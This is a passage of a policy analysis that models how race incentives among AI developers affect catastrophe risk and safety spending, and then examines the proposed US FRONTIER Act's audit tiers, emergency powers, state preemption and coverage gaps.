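where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Gan sets the scale so that at full speed the probability of a catastrophe during the takeoff period is 75 percent.

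When research is slower, developers know more about safety by the time they reach each capability level, but they also spend longer at that level. In the baseline, the benefit of knowing more outweighs the drawback of the extra time.

A catastrophe at one developer destroys the stakes of all three, but each developer considers only its own stake when choosing its speed. Suppose all three are racing and one considers arriving a month later. The delay would lower the industry's total hazard by about 0.028, which would raise the expected value of that developer's stake by about 2.8 percent. But it would lose about as much, 0.25 percent from waiting a month for its rewards and 2.5 percent from the smaller chance of winning commercial leadership. The developer therefore has no reason to slow down, even though its delay would protect each rival as much as itself.

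If all three agreed to wait a month, the hazard would fall by 0.083 and nobody would lose ground. Each would gain 8.3 percent and give up only 0.25 percent. More generally, *N* racing developers accept another month of delay only if a delay by all of them would lower total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total possible gain (one half), and *κ* measures how much a head start helps. Gan's value for *κ* is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three developers, the threshold is about 8.3 percent. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would slow them until another month was worth only *r*. Research would fall to 0.06 percent of compute, the takeoff period would last 69 months, and the risk would drop to about 6 percent.

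The accord leaves every term in this threshold unchanged, which is why Gan concludes that it will not slow the race.

### Why rivals might welcome a common rule

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study a similar problem in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). As Gan summarizes it, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. A firm that moves resources into speed gets all the benefit of its better position but bears only part of the added risk.

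The same firms could gain from a rule that bound them all. Putting Gan's baseline numbers into the model's payoff formula gives roughly the following results, with each developer's payoff in the race set to 100.

| Situation | Risk of catastrophe | One developer's payoff | Each rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 75% | 100 | 100 |
| One slows to the common rule's pace alone | 57% | 80 | 210 |
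| All follow the common rule | 6% | 330 | 330 |
| One secretly raises research to 5% of compute, the others keep the rule | 19% | 570 | 170 |

A developer that slows down alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff and more than doubles its rivals' payoffs. The rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. Under the common rule, every developer earns more than three times as much as in the race, even though the payoffs leave out all harm to the public. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, much as minimum standards can benefit both a model maker and the firm that builds on its model.

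The last row shows why a voluntary agreement on speed would probably fail. A developer can earn far more by breaking the rule while the others keep it, even if the breach is small. Five percent of compute is a tenth of what a racing developer spends on capability research.

### How added safety turns into speed

The accord's audits could still raise safety effort. Gan tests this by forcing every developer to spend more on safety while letting them choose how fast to go. The second column below, derived from Gan's equations, shows what the risk would be if developers did not change their speed.

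| Safety share of compute | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 65% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 46% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. This leaves less hazard ahead, so a month of delay removes less of it. The developers therefore choose a faster pace, which shortens the takeoff period from 18 to about 16 months.

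The developers offset about a quarter of the safety gain, but the risk still falls by 21 percentage points. Gan finds that they would offset 26 to 34 percent if audits made safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it.

The bottom row also shows a weakness in the model. With 25 percent of compute in safety and 75 percent in research, none is left for customers. Developers in the model accept this because their payoff excludes revenue from customers during the takeoff period. Real companies need that revenue to pay for chips, so they would probably keep much more compute for customers and have less left for going faster.

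The accord also does not require anything close to a 25 percent share, which is far above the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for a week in July. Gan's calculation shows what would happen if audits raised safety spending, but it does not show whether they would.

### Who gives up the compute

Whether a higher safety share speeds up or slows down the race depends on where the compute comes from. If a developer had no customers and divided all its compute between speed and safety, raising safety from 5 to 25 percent would cut capability research from 95 to at most 75 percent, so a safety minimum would also limit speed. In Gan's race, developers can take the compute from customers, so safety and speed can rise together.

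In the companion paper on safety compute, Gan asks whether the compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The regulator in that paper tries to reduce the risk from a single developer while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay of new capabilities. If customers give up the compute, every new model still arrives on its original date. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build before each new capability, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will free up when the takeoff period ends.

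If that compute can serve customers at once, delay sacrifices a lot, and taking compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. If most of it can't, because the chips are better for training than for serving customers, capability research should contribute too. In the baseline, this happens when customers would get less than about 64 percent of all compute after the takeoff period.

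A developer's present spending also matters, because a cut delays research less when the research budget is large. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking compute from capability research causes less delay than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that research later frees.

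The developer could still reduce risk substantially by taking the extra safety compute only from customer services. In the scenario, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the developer spends much of the extra compute early, when the resulting knowledge can protect more of what follows. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. But this developer has no rivals and cannot respond by speeding up, so a race would probably reverse some of the reduction.

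An auditor under the accord should therefore look at all three uses of compute. If she reported only that the safety share had doubled, the board would not know whether capability research had slowed, stayed the same or grown. If compute moved from serving customers to capability research soon after the safety share rose, that would be a sign of the offsetting that Gan predicts.

### How much depends on the assumptions

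Gan's figures describe an assumed scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put 50 percent of compute into research, and sets *κ* to the value that makes them choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive for commercial leadership would have to be for developers to race this hard, but it can't show that real developers do.

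| Change to the baseline | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| Two developers | 11% | 53% | 6% |
| Four developers | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| A head start helps half as much | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95% | 44% | 4% |
| Safety research three quarters as productive | 95% | 89% | 7% |
| Full-speed risk of 25 percent | 50% | 25% | 4% |

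Racing is much more dangerous than the common rule in every row, by between 21 and 82 percentage points. The developers' own gain from the rule varies even more. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the rule is worth only about a fifth more to each developer than the race under the payoff formula, so they would have much less reason to ask for it.

The result does not hold under some assumptions. If safety research taught developers nothing that made later models safer, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and developers would not do it even under a common rule. If the full-speed risk were below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* could make developers choose the assumed speed. This case matters because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk from AI. Gan tested the higher safety shares only in the 75 percent scenario, so the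 size of the offset at lower risk is unknown.

The comparison between 53.6 and 4.1 percent also overstates the advantage of speed limits. The common rule that achieves 4.1 percent is close to a halt, and with a 5 percent safety share it adds more than four years to the takeoff period. If the rule may delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best rule Gan finds still leaves a risk of 47 percent, not far below the 53.6 percent that developers reach by racing with a quarter of their compute in safety. In this scenario, a modest speed limit and a very large increase in safety effort would leave about the same risk, far more than the near halt would.

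### What the accord's audits could still do

Audits in the model affect only the amount or productivity of safety research, but real audits can also delay a release. Under the accord, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes the faults its auditors find, and some fixes will take longer than the planned release date allows. OpenAI has already shelved a release after poor results in its own tests. If audits delayed every developer by a similar amount, they would have the effect of a weak common limit on speed.

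This depends on the auditors being about equally strict. Suppose one developer's auditor delays it by three months and its two rivals' auditors find nothing. With Gan's value of *κ*, the delayed developer's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 29 percent. Each company picks its own auditor under the accord, so each has an incentive to avoid a strict one. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a shared minimum for audits would reduce this incentive.

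The strongest argument for the accord is that it could make a later speed limit enforceable. Restraint fails in the model partly because a developer can gain by cheating in secret. The developer that secretly raised research to 5 percent of compute would get a payoff of 570 if it went undetected, 100 if discovery sent everyone back to the race, and 330 if it kept the rule. Its expected payoff from cheating would fall below 330 once auditors caught a little over half of such breaches in time. Fines would lower the required detection rate.

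Catching a breach of that size would take good records of what every chip was doing, and at least an AAL-3 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The auditors the companies hire in December could start on the necessary records before any speed limit exists, for example by agreeing on how to count research compute and finding out which internal logs they can trust. None of this would bind a developer that wanted to go faster, but a government that later set a common rule would not have to begin by inventing a way to check it.

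Antitrust law might prevent developers from setting such a rule themselves. Gan notes that even the signatories' regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement among competitors to slow their products would probably raise more. Gan's other way of slowing the race is for every developer to publish its capability findings at once, so that none can get ahead. That seems even less likely than a legal limit, since it would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

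## The FRONTIER Act, and the developers and risks that public checks miss

Under the accord, companies choose their own auditors and set their own standards. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would instead have federally licensed assessors judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt a dangerous model. But the strictest duties would apply only to companies with both high revenue and high AI spending, and the bill as introduced would stop states from auditing most other developers.

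### Three tiers of developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The company's other duties depend on how much revenue it and its affiliates earned, and how much they spent on AI development, over the previous 36 months.

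Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model's files or the loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

A *large* developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department, and hire an independent auditor every year. This compliance audit closely resembles Illinois's, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, leaving developers less room to weaken them.

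A *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months.

The sponsors' June draft set the revenue threshold for IVO audits at $500 million a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The new threshold of $5 billion over three years averages about $1.7 billion a year, so the bill limits IVO audits, its most thorough check, to larger companies than the draft did.

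The fine for most violations is up to $1 million, but each day counts as a separate violation. A company that went 200 days without a required audit could owe $200 million. State attorneys general could also sue if they had signed up to receive the reports.

### Judging whether a framework is good enough

A developer subject to a compliance audit can still promise less. The model of promises and audits from the section on California and Illinois can be extended to show what an adequacy assessment adds. Suppose an assessor decides that a safety level of 0.60 is adequate, and the developer loses *h* for each unit its promise falls below that level. The developer never promises more than 0.60, and all other numbers stay the same.

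| Checks | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict compliance audit only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Compliance audit and adequacy assessment, small loss (*h* = 10) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Compliance audit and adequacy assessment, larger loss (*h* = 20) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Adequacy assessment of the document only (*h* = 20) | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With *h* at 20, the developer no longer gains by promising less. For each unit it cuts from the promise, it avoids 30 in expected audit penalties but loses 15 in goodwill and 20 after the assessment. The last row shows that the assessor has to look beyond the document, because a developer whose conduct went unchecked would write an excellent framework and ignore most of it. The bill's IVOs would examine governance, monitoring and safeguards as well as the framework, and their reports would also cover how well the developer follows it.

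The effect of an assessment depends on what the assessor considers adequate. An assessor satisfied with 0.30 would change nothing in this example. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 10 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $100 billion. Read literally, the definition would not require a $1 billion safeguard that cut the chance to 2 percent, even though the safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $80 billion. The Under Secretary could close this gap when setting minimum requirements for assessments.

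Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers this approach to writing technical standards into law, because assessors can change their methods as models change. He calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. But this flexibility also means that two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, which would then have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

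### What follows from a bad assessment

After receiving a report, a very large developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommended fixes. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether this is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report.

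The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the fixes. The developer could answer every letter on time, leave the fault in place and avoid a fine. The bill does tell the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase could refer to the assessors instead of the developers. *h* is therefore hard to predict, and it might consist only of embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit.

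The next step up is an emergency order, which requires a present or impending catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps before a risk reaches that point.

The incentives for assessors look better. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This resembles the vigilant pay of Bova and colleagues, because the assessor is penalized for what it misses. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, though the bill doesn't require any.

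The license rule could also encourage overreporting. An IVO that lists 200 possible weaknesses is less likely to lose its license than one that lists only the five it considers serious, but the developer may then struggle to tell which ones matter. Lawsuits would add little discipline, since the bill makes IVOs immune unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

### Emergency orders and state law

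The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of any frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violators would face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order would face up to ten years in prison.

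This power applies to all three tiers, so it covers developers that are not audited. But only the Secretary holds it. If the Secretary declined to act, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate companies that use AI.

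The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law for more companies than its own duties cover. The preemption protects any company that builds or owns an AI model, whatever its size, so a state could not require an audit of a developer too small for the federal one. For example, Illinois would require an audit of a developer that has revenue of $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. The bill would not require that audit and would stop Illinois from requiring it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made a similar objection to the June draft in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, calling it a trade of "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

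The June draft also protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not. California's protections would probably remain in force, since they fall outside the three preempted areas.

### The bill's prospects and its rivals

At the start of December 2026, the bill had not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could reach the floor in December. In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans still wanted to pass this summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3. The measure it describes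 would fund a federal AI standards center, so it may be a different part of their package.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and override only state laws weaker than the bill. She released an outline on November 19 but not the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

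A federal floor would let Illinois keep auditing the company in the example above. But a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some respects and weaker in others. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law protects people more. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

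OpenAI supports the requirement for independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, a spokesperson told CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). This fits the theory that developers gain from a rule that binds their rivals too. The requirement would also ask little more of OpenAI, which had already agreed to outside auditors and embedded evaluators.

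Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks private audits alone are not enough. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuse on X, compares the two plans and warns that either could become a bottleneck. If only three firms qualified as assessors and each appointment took nine months, the shortage could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban.

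The bill's text answers part of this objection. A new company doesn't need an IVO until it is very large, and even then it doesn't need the IVO's approval before releasing a model. The risk is to a company that has just crossed the size threshold, because it has only 90 days to hire an IVO once the requirement is in force. If the wait for an IVO were nine months, the company would be about 180 days late and could owe up to $180 million through no fault of its own. Suspending the deadline while a company can document that it is searching for an IVO would solve this problem.

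The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one developer's policy proposals, suggests that with about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private market of assessors. But a government agency would have to compete with developers for the same experts, as the EU's AI Office has found. If companies also had to wait for the agency's approval before each release, a staff shortage would delay every model.

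*How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. That ability would help once something had gone wrong, but the requirement wouldn't show whether a developer's other precautions were adequate.

### Who and what the rules reach

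The table compares the bill as introduced in July with existing laws. An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download.

| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Risks | Internal deployment | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk; the Commission can add others | No minimum | In the Code of Practice: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | The Code includes it; the Act's reach before a model enters the market is disputed | Full duties if they pose systemic risk |
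| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Most duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophes from help with weapons, from crimes or cyberattacks by a model without human oversight, or from loss of control | In the framework; regular risk summaries to the state | No exemption |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California | In the framework, if use is extensive | No exemption |
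| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California | In the framework and risk summaries, both of which the auditor checks | No exemption |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; for IVOs, above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | As in California, plus help with cyberweapons | In the framework, risk summaries and IVO assessments; emergency orders can stop it | No exemption; releasing the weights can require a new report |

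The four American texts define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in damage without meeting this definition. Harmful manipulation counts only if it leads to one of the listed events. The EU's list of risks is broader, and its compute threshold is one-tenth as high.

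A large US laboratory such as Anthropic is subject to all of these rules. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than three times the bill's highest revenue threshold, and it very probably meets the spending test. An IVO would also examine its internal models.

A well-funded laboratory without revenue would escape most public checks. Suppose a company has raised $15 billion, spent $12 billion of it on AI and sold nothing. It has passed the bill's highest spending threshold, but it remains in the lowest tier because it has no revenue. It would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not need a framework or an auditor. The state laws would also exempt it from most duties. The EU's rules have no revenue test, but they apply only if the company puts a model on the European market, and it may use its model only in-house.

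A foreign developer of open-weight models may fall below the American thresholds because it trains with less compute or earns little from models it gives away. The EU's lower compute threshold is more likely to cover it. Even if an American law applied, officials would struggle to inspect or fine a company with no staff or property in the United States. An emergency order would also come too late for copies people had already downloaded. The order extends to modified versions of the model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not bind an unconnected person running a copy on her own computers.

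A firm that adapts another company's model usually has no duties as a frontier developer. In the EU, it takes on those duties only for a major modification, which under the Commission's guidelines is one that uses more than a third of the original training compute. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It adds fine-tuning compute to the compute of the original training run, so even a small change to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could arguably create a new frontier model. The more natural reading is that a developer must have used that much compute itself. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute, so a firm could make a model much more dangerous without coming under the rules.

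### How developers might use the gaps

Some companies may stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties above it. There is no data yet on whether this happens with AI audits, because the laws are too new. The revenue thresholds probably give companies little reason to limit their growth. If an IVO and the work it prompted cost $20 million a year, and the company kept 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it would gain from staying below the threshold only if it gave up less than $100 million in annual revenue. Few fast-growing developers could limit their growth so precisely.

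The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A company planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could shrink it by 6 percent, stay under the limit and lose very little performance. The leading laboratories would fall too far behind if they stayed below the limit, so avoiding it is mainly useful to the companies behind them. The bill also counts security and evaluation as AI development spending. A company just under $10 billion could therefore cross into the highest tier by spending more on safety, or on any other part of AI development.

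Companies could also move risky work to stages or countries that nobody checks. A developer in the lowest tier must publish a report only when it releases a model, so it could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing anything. The 2026 incidents show that internal use can be dangerous and less well protected, but they are not evidence that developers moved work there to escape a law, because no American audit duty was in force.

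Export controls show that a rule tied to a location can miss work that companies can do elsewhere. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in data centers abroad. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to address this loophole. This is only indirect evidence that audits would drive companies abroad, because renting chips is easier than relocating a laboratory and its staff.

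It is harder for outsiders to see when a company moves effort from unaudited to audited risks. For example, a company might have a safety team of 100 people, with half working on cyberattacks, which auditors check, and half on manipulation, which they do not. If protection against each risk grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, and audits make work on cyberattacks twice as valuable to the company, its best split becomes 80 and 20. Protection against cyberattacks then rises by 26 percent and protection against manipulation falls by 37 percent. If the public cares equally about both, it ends up about 5 percent less protected overall. To keep 50 people on manipulation at the new ratio, the company would have to expand the team to 250.

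These numbers are invented, and no study has measured such a shift at an AI developer. Evidence from paper mills suggests the opposite, since the treatment that reduced one pollutant also removed another. Some AI safety work also addresses more than one risk. For example, a system that monitors agents for break-ins may also catch them deceiving their users. Developers are more likely to move effort away from an unaudited risk when working on it requires its own specialists and tests.

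Regulators could limit the shift by having assessors examine a few risks outside the legal definition each year, without announcing which ones beforehand. Developers would then have a reason to keep some staff working on all such risks. The EU already gives companies that sell there a reason to work on manipulation, provided the AI Office asks about it.

### Regulating companies or models

The gaps depend partly on whether the law applies to companies or to individual models. Rules for companies suit risks that can't be found by testing a single model, such as poor security, weak management or unsafe internal use. They also avoid arguments about when a modified model counts as new, and a company can't escape them by splitting its work among several smaller models.

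Rules for models target the danger more directly, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its owner has no revenue. But compute is an imperfect sign of danger. A small model trained for hacking may be riskier than a large one trained to translate, and better methods let companies build equally capable models with less compute every year.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, using compute to decide who is a frontier developer and money to decide how closely to check them. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte defends this narrow coverage by saying it directs oversight to "the largest developers and most advanced models". Dangerous abilities will probably appear first at those companies, which can also afford the checks. A $1 million audit would take a tenth of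 a small company's $10 million budget. There are also few qualified assessors, and any time they spent on harmless small companies would leave less for the dangerous ones.

This defence justifies sparing small companies, but not using a revenue test to keep a laboratory that has spent $12 billion out of the top tier. Such a laboratory can pay for an assessment as easily as a rival with customers. A spending test alone would include it without adding any small firms.

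The defence also becomes weaker as abilities spread. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years and half that in three, below the bill's limit. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Bringing that later model under federal rules would therefore take a new act of Congress, even if the model were as dangerous as the one assessors examine today.
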